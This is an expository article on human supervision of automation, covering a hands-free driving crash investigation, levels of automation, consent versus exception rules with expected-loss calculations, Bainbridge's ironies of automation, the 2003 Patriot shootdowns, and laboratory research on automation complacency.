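# Human reliance on automation that acts until someone intervenes, in driving and other supervisory control tasks

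## Supervising a machine that acts on its own

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches it work and steps in when something goes wrong. Pilots and power-station operators have worked this way for decades, and ordinary drivers have done so more recently.

Ford's BlueCruise, for example, allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways at up to 80 mph, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. It combines cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car in front, with a steering system that keeps the car centred in its lane. The driver picks a speed and switches the system on, and the car steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver watches for anything the car may mishandle, such as a stopped vehicle, judges whether the car is going to slow for it, and brakes or steers if in doubt. Once the trouble is past,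 the driver hands control back and the cycle repeats. Handing control back requires visible lane lines on both sides, a car in the middle of its lane, eyes on the road and some pressure on the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs a crash in which a driver's supervision of the automation failed. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise engaged, towards a Honda stopped in the same lane. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes sharply and missed the Honda. In the last five seconds before impact, during which the Ford covered some 165 metres, its driver looked mostly at the centre screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. He glanced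 at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked before the Ford hit the Honda, whose driver died.

Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control does not slow for vehicles its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, and the owner's manual does not specifically mention it. Automatic emergency braking was on but detected no hazard. The camera that tracks the driver's gaze rated him attentive throughout. The NTSB put the driver's failure to respond first among the causes. It listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the position of the Honda, whose driver had been drinking. Whether that order is right depends on what can reasonably be expected of the driver of such a car.

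### Where the idea came from

Supervisory control arose from the problem of operating machines at a distance. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered how a person on Earth could work a mechanical arm on the moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator with a joystick has to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again. They proposed letting the remote machine make limited decisions of its own while someone on Earth supervised. Sheridan later recounted in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the scheme turned out to have advantages even with no delay, because a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when it is about to hit or drop something.

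The term "supervisory control" comes from the office, where a supervisor gives staff general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, divides the supervisor's job into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. The supervisor alternates quickly between monitoring and making small adjustments, while learning feeds back into planning only over long intervals.

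They also distinguished a strict sense of the term from a loose one. In the loose sense, a computer need only turn raw data into a readable display, or a command into detailed movements. In the strict sense, the computer closes the control loop itself by sensing, acting, sensing the result and acting again, with only general authorisation from the person. The strict sense is the relevant one here because such a process continues whether or not anyone is watching. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to stop the doors closing.

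### How much the machine does

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, ranked the ways of dividing a task between person and computer on a ten-level scale. Their table ran to three pages. Later writers usually print something like this:

1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
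3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
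10. The computer decides and acts alone, and the person has no say.

At level 5, the machine acts only if a person approves, so someone who has dozed off blocks the action. This is called management by consent. Under management by exception, which begins at level 6, the machine acts unless someone stops it, and the same sleeping person lets the action through. A car that steers itself is well past the level at which a machine waits for approval.

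A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of a task the machine performs. A machine may gather nearly all the information and take none of the action, or the reverse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) illustrates the scheme with THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. THAAD gathers and analyses information and selects a response largely by itself, but leaves the execution under human control. BlueCruise differs from THAAD most at the last stage, since it steers and brakes without waiting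 for anyone. The phrase "degree of automation" covers both the stages a machine performs and its authority in each. Designers can also let the machine's share of the task vary while the system is running, which is called adaptive automation when the machine determines the timing.

The car industry uses its own scale, whose numbers do not correspond to the ten levels above. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that most regulators and manufacturers refer to, defines six levels: no driving automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). For the person in the driver's seat, the boundary that matters is between Levels 2 and 3.

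At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and notice any problem unaided. PAVE's *SAE Levels* (2026), a public handout on the scale, states that users of such features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At Level 3 the car drives itself within set limits. The driver may look away but can expect a request to take over when the system reaches its limits, and must then do so. If nobody responds, the car may do something like stop in its lane. Levels 4 and 5 never require a takeover.

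BlueCruise is a Level 2 system whether or not the driver's hands are on the wheel. SAE International applies the level to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, and one car may offer several, although people often speak of "a Level 2 car". The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the driver, not what the driver does, so it is no evidence that anybody is watching the road. Someone who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it.

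### Trust, reliance, complacency and automation bias

Accident reports and newspapers use these words almost interchangeably. They name different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Trust is roughly the belief that the machine will do what one wants. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that people's behaviour depends on how trustworthy they think the machine is, not on how trustworthy it actually is. An operator who doubts a sound system will waste time checking it.

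Reliance is the behavior of leaving a machine to act, or of staying passive because it has raised no alarm. Acting on an alarm or recommendation is compliance. Reliance often follows trust but doesn't require it. A tired driver may doubt the automated steering and leave it on anyway. Sheridan and Hennessy also cite a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators would hand a task to a computer despite ready evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

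Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, so that failures go unnoticed or are noticed late. Calling someone complacent, unlike saying that they rely on the system, is a judgment, so someone has to decide how much checking would have been enough. A driver who rests their hands in their lap while using BlueCruise is relying on it, which Ford allows. Looking at a screen for most of five seconds at 75 mph is complacent by almost any standard, but many cases are less clear.

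Automation bias is a fault of judgement in which people use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. It can lead to omission errors, such as missing a stopped car because the driver took a silent collision warning as proof that the lane was clear, and commission errors, such as following the navigation system the wrong way up a one-way street. Parasuraman and colleagues note that the more reliable an imperfect decision aid is, the more likely people are to follow its occasional bad advice uncritically, because they so seldom encounter any.

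Reliance and complacency overlap in practice. A person may miss a hazard because they checked too little, because they gave too much weight to the lack of a warning, or both, and investigators can seldom tell which from the record of a crash. In the San Antonio case, the NTSB uses "overreliance" to cover both excess dependence (reliance) and a failure to monitor (complacency).

### Bainbridge's ironies

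*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the supervisor's job is so hard. It deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers of automatic systems tend to see human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and try to get rid of them. But designers also make mistakes, which become a major source of operating trouble, and operators are still needed for whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. These remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers give little thought to supporting them. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

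Taking over from automation requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new value with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators who have lost this skill also have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Because operators take over when something is wrong and unusual actions are needed, they should be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment, but they are unlikely to be either.

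Knowledge decays as well. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly forget what they learn in a classroom without practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must intervene immediately has no time to do this and decides on very little information.

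Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge held that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms must therefore monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Human monitoring is also logically flawed, because the computer is used where it can weigh more factors faster and so make better decisions than the operator, who therefore cannot check those decisions as they are made. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers thought inadequate.

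Automation leaves people with the hardest moments of the job and takes away the practice and continuous attention that those moments require. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most spending on operator training, because the work itself provides so little. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, failing that, train regularly on a simulator, but conceded that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

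Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and she does not argue against automation as such. She cites simulator work in which people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot when they had to handle the full complexity of a cockpit. Not all of her argument applies to motorway driving, because a road gives drivers more to look at than a dial does, and most drivers still drive by hand for part of the week. The driver of the Chevrolet in San Antonio got round the same Honda, so someone who saw the hazard could avoid it.

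Bainbridge's argument about timing applies more strongly to driving than to chemical plants. She thought an operator has time to work out what is happening if a plant can safely drift for several minutes, but a failure that unfolds within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of emergency braking to identify a stationary car with enough confidence to act in conditions like those on Interstate 10, which left the driver to respond.

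## Acting only with consent or acting unless stopped

The driver of the Ford in San Antonio never approved driving on towards the stopped Honda. His approval was not required because BlueCruise works under management by exception, which means it acts unless the driver intervenes. Under management by consent, it would need the driver's approval before each stretch of road, and the car would stop if he was looking at the centre screen and did not give it. Such stops might be acceptable in a car park, but on an interstate they would cause other crashes.

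As long as the person is paying attention, the two rules lead to much the same actions. When attention lapses, a machine that needs consent delays its good actions along with its bad ones. This also makes the lapse easier to notice, because the machine stops and somebody complains. If the machine acts unless stopped, a lapse has no visible effect until the machine makes a mistake, which may take months. Until then, an operator who ignores everything has the same record as one who checks everything.

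Management by exception, in which automation acts unless a person stops it, covers quite different arrangements. Some systems announce an action and leave time for a veto. An automated car on a motorway gives no such notice, so the driver has to detect an error as well as stop it.

### The expected loss of each rule

Suppose a machine is about to act. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *a* the chance that the person is attending in time to respond, and *d* the chance that an attentive person recognises a wrong action. A wrong action that goes through costs *E*. A right action that waits because nobody answers costs *D*. Asking for approval costs *r* each time, in the person's effort and the machine's idle seconds. Then, on average:

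Loss under consent = p·a·(1 − d)·E + (1 − p)·(1 − a)·D + r

Loss under exception = p·(1 − a·d)·E

Under consent a wrong action gets through only if someone looks at it and approves it by mistake. Under exception it also gets through whenever nobody looks. Subtracting one line from the other gives:

Exception minus consent = (1 − a)·[p·E − (1 − p)·D] − r

The chance of recognising an error, *d*, has dropped out. The chance that an attentive person wrongly stops a good action would also drop out, since it adds the same amount to both losses. Apart from the burden of asking, the rules differ only when nobody is attending. The choice between them then depends on whether letting wrong actions through would do more harm, on average, than holding up right ones.

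Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that 2% of proposed actions are wrong, the person is attentive 80% of the time, and an attentive person recognises 70% of errors. Each wrong action taken is a loss of 1,000 units, each right action not taken because the request went unanswered is a loss of 10, and each request is a loss of 1. The average loss per proposed action is then 7.8 units if the system acts only with consent: 4.8 from errors approved by mistake, about 2 from unanswered requests and 1 from the requests themselves. It is 8.8 if the system acts unless stopped.

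| Illustrative case | Loss under consent | Loss under exception |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| An unanswered right action costs 30 instead of 10 | 11.7 | 8.8 |
| Approval becomes a habit, and people recognise only 30% of errors put to them | 14.2 | 8.8 |

Consent does better until the loss from an unanswered action reaches about 15 units. The last row drops the weakest assumption in the algebra, that people are equally good at recognising errors under both rules. A request for approval may rouse someone whose attention has drifted, which favours consent. But a long run of requests that all deserve approval may teach the same person to approve without reading, as many users of software that asks permission do. In this example, a modest habit of this kind is enough to make consent the worse rule, because it loses its advantage once the share of errors recognised under it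 falls from 70% to just under 64%.

The loss from delay is seldom fixed either. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines an "expected cost of delayed action" that could stand in for *D*. It is the expected value of the best action available now minus the expected value of the best action available later, with each possible state of the world weighted by its probability. Both expected values use the same probabilities, so the measure leaves out anything a person might learn while waiting.

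When a nuclear reactor is close to a critical state, waiting for an operator's consent becomes much more dangerous with every second, while an unnecessary shutdown loses some electricity. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) accept management by exception, in which automation acts unless a person stops it, for cases like this. They consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is far less certain.

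*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that build and test software, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer, nobody can consent to each action beforehand. The paper ranks reversibility above every other criterion for how far to automate, because an error is only a setback if someone can undo the action. Reversibility matters especially when the automation acts unless stopped, since the person may well notice an error only afterwards.

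Designers can also mix the two rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of a software agent's actions should go ahead without review. If *s* is that share, *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm of one unreviewed action, and *β* is the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the cost per action is (1 − s)·c + s·h·(1 + βs). If errors do not spread, the best policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *c* and nothing otherwise. If they do spread and *h* is below *c*, the best share can lie between 0 and 1, at s = (c − h)/(2βh). In the paper's example, *h* is a third of *c* and the best share is 78%, so a person reviews about one action in five. The calculation assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, although reviewers can miss errors.

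Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, took up a neighbouring problem: whether a person or a machine should have the job of detecting a failure. Their criterion needs the rate at which each misses failures and the rate at which each raises false alarms, along with the prior probability of failure and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. With those inputs, expected value favours the machine when

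q·(person's miss rate − machine's miss rate)·M > (1 − q)·(machine's false-alarm rate − person's false-alarm rate)·F

where *q* is the chance of a failure, *M* is what it is worth to catch a failure instead of missing it, and *F* is what it is worth to avoid a false alarm. If failures occur once in a thousand cases, a machine that misses one percentage point fewer of them but raises one point more false alarms is worth having only if *M* is more than 999 times *F*. Rarity therefore counts heavily against a jumpy detector.

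This analysis assigns the task to either the person or the machine. Both are involved when the machine acts only with consent or acts unless stopped, and the result depends on what the machine does when the person doesn't respond. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare modes of automation. Extending it to these two rules means treating the person's silence as a decision with its own error rate.

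### What pilots prefer and what they miss

The researchers Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots to compare consent, exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. They moved towards exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. This shift is consistent with the algebra, since time pressure makes a delay more harmful, workload makes answering more burdensome, and an error does less harm in a less critical task.

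Preferences don't measure performance, though. The automation had surprised about 78% of the pilots at some time, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works in practice. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance made incompatible demands or because the automation carried out a sound clearance in an unsuitable way. The pilots could refuse the automation's proposed actions, but they often missed the conflict and let the actions go ahead, especially when short of time. They did worst when the conflict was in how the automation carried out the clearance, above all when it did more than they expected.

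People who check only that automation did what they asked can miss other changes it made. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of a pilot who enters a new landing runway into the flight management computer. Some of these computers then delete all the altitude restrictions on the descent, on the assumption that a new runway means a new approach. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to meet those restrictions. Pilots often check only that the runway has changed, so they can miss the deletion.

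Olson also describes a simulator study of a system that loaded clearances directly into the aircraft's computers. Pilots using it were less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice when a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, some assumed the autopilot was faulty and began troubleshooting it. They had approved the clearance only as a formality, which left them poorly placed to intervene later.

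Automation that acts unless stopped depends on a person being able to stop it quickly, which may be difficult. In a study of airline pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, and the rest concerned taking manual control. Pilots often want the automation to do something else rather than stop, which requires them to type in new instructions.

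In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilots pushed on the controls to descend. The aircraft's design at the time did not let pilots override the autopilot by pushing against it, and they did not realize they needed to disconnect it. The aircraft pitched up almost to the vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

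### When to intervene

Management by exception began as advice to managers. In 1911, Frederick Taylor recommended that managers receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results, so that they would be free to think about policy. Computers later took over the assistant's work. In the 1990s, aviation planners hoped to apply the same idea to air traffic control. Under "free flight", pilots would choose their own routes and keep their distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

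Dekker and Woods (1999) tried out that job in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, before anyone had built the system. They brought together an airline dispatcher, a pilot and four working controllers who averaged almost 14 years' experience. The group studied the proposed rules from mock pages of future handbooks, then gathered around a static, paper-like picture of a future radar screen and worked through an incident together.

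Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft's transponder, which identifies it to radar, began sending the code for a radio failure. The pilot had just reported starting to climb from 33,000 feet, and the aircraft's altitude reports had become unreliable. The aircraft was flying to its home base, so it might continue there or land at the nearest suitable airport.

One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that suddenly controlling so many would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Another suggestion, having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, would overload an already busy controller. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, and might bring the two closer together. A general warning would be of little use when nobody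 knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end one controller wondered, "do we have to do anything?", and another pointed out that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods traced the trouble to three interdependent decisions: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from each. An early intervention has to be broad because nobody yet knows which aircraft the problem will affect. That reduces capacity and adds to the controller's workload, and pilots who see no problem may resist. A controller who waits until the evidence justifies intervening will know which aircraft are in danger, but must then give a few of them detailed instructions while the situation deteriorates, and may be able to do little that helps.

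Experience may not stop controllers from intervening late. After a close call, they tend to intervene earlier. But an early intervention prevents the problem and leaves no evidence that there was going to be one, so they drift back to intervening late until the next close call.

An automatic alarm does not solve the problem either, because someone has to choose its threshold in advance. A low threshold triggers alerts too early to be meaningful, while a high one leaves the supervisor to take over a situation that is already going wrong. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, such as two aircraft converging, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is in charge is not coping with the anomaly. A computer can measure convergence far more easily than it can make that judgment. Dekker and Woods would prefer the machine to report continuously how hard it is working to keep things on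 target, so that the supervisor can look into a difficulty before it leads to a handover.

The study involved only six people, who discussed a static picture without time pressure, and nobody ran the same incident under today's rules or under consent for comparison. It also does not show how often the dilemma would arise. But the lack of time pressure makes the result more striking, because the group still did not agree on an intervention. Dekker and Woods found the same interdependence in other incidents they staged, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, in which supervisors who were unsure how their actions would interact with the automatic corrections often let faults escalate.

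In the expected-loss formulas, the *d* for exception has to include both noticing an error and still being able to stop it, because noticing an error too late protects nobody. This *d* shrinks as the person waits for better evidence.

### One operator and several aircraft

The most direct comparison of the two rules comes from simulators in which one person supervises several uncrewed aircraft. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators look for targets with up to four aircraft, under manual control, consent or exception, and also varied the quality of the decision aid. According to a summary by Cummings and colleagues, consent gave the best performance, the most trust and the best ratings of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

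It is less clear how reliable this result is. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a follow-up by Ruff's group found no difference between consent and exception. But the 2007 review by Cummings and colleagues cites both studies in favour of consent. Cummings and Mitchell also object that Ruff's group applied a single level of automation to the whole job. Keeping an aircraft stable, steering it along a route and choosing what to do at a target are different tasks, and an operator may benefit from approving a strike but not from approving every turn.

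Their own experiment therefore automated the flying completely, fixed the navigation at an intermediate level of automation and varied only the help with the mission. Twelve people, mostly students and military personnel, trained for 90 minutes to two hours, then ran two half-hour missions, each with four aircraft attacking air defences on a tight schedule. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. A third version flagged busy periods and recommended schedule changes. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons when preset conditions were met, unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand.

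When the workload was low, people worked in much the same way with all four versions. Those with the veto box showed signs of automation bias. Those with recommendations became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule, although the computer's advice dealt with only one conflict at a time. This is some evidence against letting a computer act unless stopped, but it comes from twelve people, and none of the four versions was a pure case of consent, in which the computer proposes a shot and waits. The experiment mainly compares people who fired for themselves with people who could stop a computer from firing.

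Requiring consent also led to errors in work by Dunlap (2006), which Cummings and colleagues also review. Operators supervised four, six or eight uncrewed combat aircraft that proposed targets and routes, and could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. They got used to accepting proposals because these were usually right. At higher levels of automation, they approved more attacks on things that were not targets. The final design allowed four aircraft per operator.

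*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* nevertheless recommends that a person make the final decision wherever lives are at stake, unless the machine is perfectly reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues also want the person to take part in the steps leading up to the decision, rather than only approve the result, partly because a machine that presents only its best option can hide the raw information needed to question that option. Dunlap's operators had the final say but had lost the habit of working out an answer before seeing the machine's.

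### Why more machines mean fewer questions

Designers keep moving towards exception even though consent does at least as well in several of these experiments. The main reason is that each request for approval takes some of a person's time, and one person has limited time to divide among the machines.

Roboticists estimate how many machines one person can handle with a quantity called fan-out:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

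Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to set it up for the next such stretch. Together they determine fan-out, the number of such machines one operator can handle. If a machine runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, its fan-out is ten, because the operator can help nine others while it runs. If the designer makes it stop for approval every four minutes instead, its fan-out falls to five. In theory, replacing approval with a veto lengthens neglect time, so fewer operators can handle the same number of machines.

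Cummings and colleagues compared nine studies, eight of uncrewed vehicles and one of air traffic control. One person managed four or five vehicles when the automation needed consent for mission decisions and some navigation was automated. One person managed eight to twelve only when the automation carried out navigation or mission decisions unless stopped, or when even more was automated. They warn that they assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies with other purposes, and that most of the studies relied on expert observation to judge whether control was "effective". The vehicles also differed greatly.

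The highest figure, twelve, came from a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles in which, according to the review, mission decisions required the operator's consent. The missiles flew and navigated entirely on their own, and the operator dealt only with the mission. A designer can therefore ask the operator fewer questions by automating routine decisions, and still require approval for important ones.

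Fan-out overstates how many machines a person can manage, because the formula assumes that the machines need help one after another, in perfect order, while real requests bunch together. If the ten machines' neglect and interaction times vary at random around their averages of nine minutes and one minute (exponentially, in the usual textbook queue), the operator is idle for about a sixth of the time. Yet more than three in four requests arrive while the operator is busy, and the average request waits two minutes. With five machines, the average wait falls to about half a minute, but the operator is idle for more than half of the time, which will tempt an employer who sees only the idle time to add machines.

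Under consent, a machine waiting for the operator stands still, which causes delay. Under exception, an action with a 30-second veto window goes ahead if the operator is occupied elsewhere for those 30 seconds, however attentive the operator is. In the notation used earlier, *a* falls with every machine added. In one model that Cummings and colleagues describe, missed targets and delays from slow human decisions counted against a mission. The best number of combat aircraft per operator was between two and four, and performance fell markedly beyond about five.

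Robotaxi companies use a mixture of the two approaches. In ordinary traffic the car drives itself and no one watches it continuously. When the software cannot resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it contacts a remote assistant, who may answer a question or suggest a path. At Waymo, the largest American operator, the car keeps control of the driving and its software can reject the suggestion. In these harder cases the arrangement resembles acting only with consent, and a car that gets no answer typically waits.

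Remote assistance is vulnerable because many cars may request help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had sent a concentrated burst of requests to confirm what they should do at junctions without working lights, and that the backlog delayed some cars and added to the congestion. Average fan-out is a poor guide to such events, because a single cause makes the requests arrive together. Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, so it offers no protection against errors the software misses, which a driver in the seat would at least have had a chance to catch.

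### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence adopted management by exception for similar reasons. The US Army's Patriot missile system, which entered service in the early 1980s, automated some decisions so that its crew could handle more threats and respond faster. In *The Human Side of Automation*, written for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. They also report what they call an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 war in Iraq, and attribute these to the system misclassifying what it was tracking.

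In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings and colleagues, drawing on the Army's review, report that the system was designed to act on the computer's solution unless operators vetoed it within about 15 seconds. The operators did not veto it. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they admitted that they lacked training in a very complicated system. Cummings and colleagues see this as automation bias in combat, and cite laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

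In fifteen seconds, the operator has to notice what the computer is about to do, find out what the track really is, decide and act. Only noticing and acting depend mainly on alertness. To identify the track, the operator needs information that does not come from the same faulty classification. An operator who sees a "missile" on the screen and has no other source has no grounds for a veto. The chance of recognising the error, *d*, is then close to zero, so the expected loss under exception becomes *p*·*E*, whether or not the operator is paying attention.

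Requiring consent would have helped less than one might hope, because an attentive operator who believes the display will approve a launch as readily as they would let an automatic one proceed. A requirement to approve each launch protects a friendly aircraft if the operator hesitates or does not answer, but it also leaves an incoming ballistic missile unopposed in the same circumstances. Which rule is better depends on the target. Delay can be fatal against a ballistic missile, whereas there may be more reason to wait when the target is an unidentified aircraft. If the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, however, the crew will be working under the rule chosen for missiles when requiring consent would suit the situation better.

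Hawley and colleagues think that modern threats approach too fast, and the work has become too complex, for the Army to go back to manual control. But they criticize the job left to the crew. Automation had turned operators into supervisors, they argue, without anyone understanding well what a supervisor's job is, how equipment should support it or how to train people for it. They expect supervisors to lose situation awareness and skill unless designers and trainers plan for it. On this view, the Army had given its crews a veto without much of what they needed to use it: practice, trustworthy displays and enough time to check the machine's decisions.

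## Why people check a reliable machine less

The expected-loss formulas for consent and exception treat *a*, the chance that a person is paying attention in time to respond, as a fixed number, but it depends partly on the machine. People tend to check a machine less when it works steadily and they have other things to do, so improving the machine may lower *a*. Psychologists have studied this in the laboratory since the early 1990s and still disagree about whether people are at fault for checking less.

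### One automated task among three

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence. Across two experiments, 40 people worked at a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer in half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks near a set level, and watched engine gauges for readings that strayed out of range. An automatic routine monitored the gauges and corrected any malfunction it detected. When it missed one, it gave no sign (a silent failure), so the person had to notice the stray pointer and press a key.

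The experimenters varied the share of malfunctions the routine caught. It stayed at 87.5% for some people and at about 56% for others, and for the rest it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected about 33% of the routine's failures on average, against 82% for those with changing reliability. Detection depended on whether reliability was constant or changing. The number of failures cannot be the whole explanation, because people with changing reliability met fewer failures over time than those whose routine stayed at 56%.

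When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving only the gauges to watch, people detected failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the pointers and knew what to do. Half an hour of watching had not worn them out either, as the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge drew on might have led one to expect. But even the better routine missed a malfunction every few minutes, far more often than any equipment a regulator would allow in a cockpit, so the result is little evidence of how well people would watch a gauge that goes wrong once a year.

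Later experiments have moved closer to that case. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising three search feeds in which the automation made only two errors, one missed target and one false alarm. Of these participants, 34% noticed the miss and 67% noticed the false alarm. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when the workload was high. Unlike a false alarm, a miss puts nothing on the screen for a person to dispute, so only someone who is already checking will find it.

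### How attention drifts away

The most widely cited explanation comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review that treats complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A neglected joystick task goes wrong within seconds, while neglecting a gauge usually has no consequences, so people attend more to the manual task.

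As a person's attention moves away from a reliable machine, they take in less of the raw information that would reveal a failure. They can even look straight at a dial without registering that it is wrong. When Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, close to the joystick task, people working with automation of constant reliability still missed failures.

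Skipping a check usually does no harm, because the machine is working anyway. Each time, the person learns that the next check can wait too, so the habit grows stronger. Noticing a failure weakens the habit. This would explain why changing reliability protected people against it in the 1993 study, since each low-reliability period gave them new failures to notice.

However, the correction works only if the person notices the failure. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, people's trust fell when they detected the automation's errors and rose when they missed them. Those who missed a failure counted it as another success, so the people who check least also learn the least about the consequences of not checking.

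The same learning occurs without any automation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in May 2015. In the morning, a track crew had walked back from their work site with trains still running, and nothing had happened. After lunch they assumed they could do it again without having the line blocked. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part.

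*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation built from simple connected units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduces the basic loss of monitoring, the benefit of varying the automation's reliability, the influence of task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. It does so without simulating laziness or any other attitude to the work, which suggests that the effect requires little psychology. However, reproducing known results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

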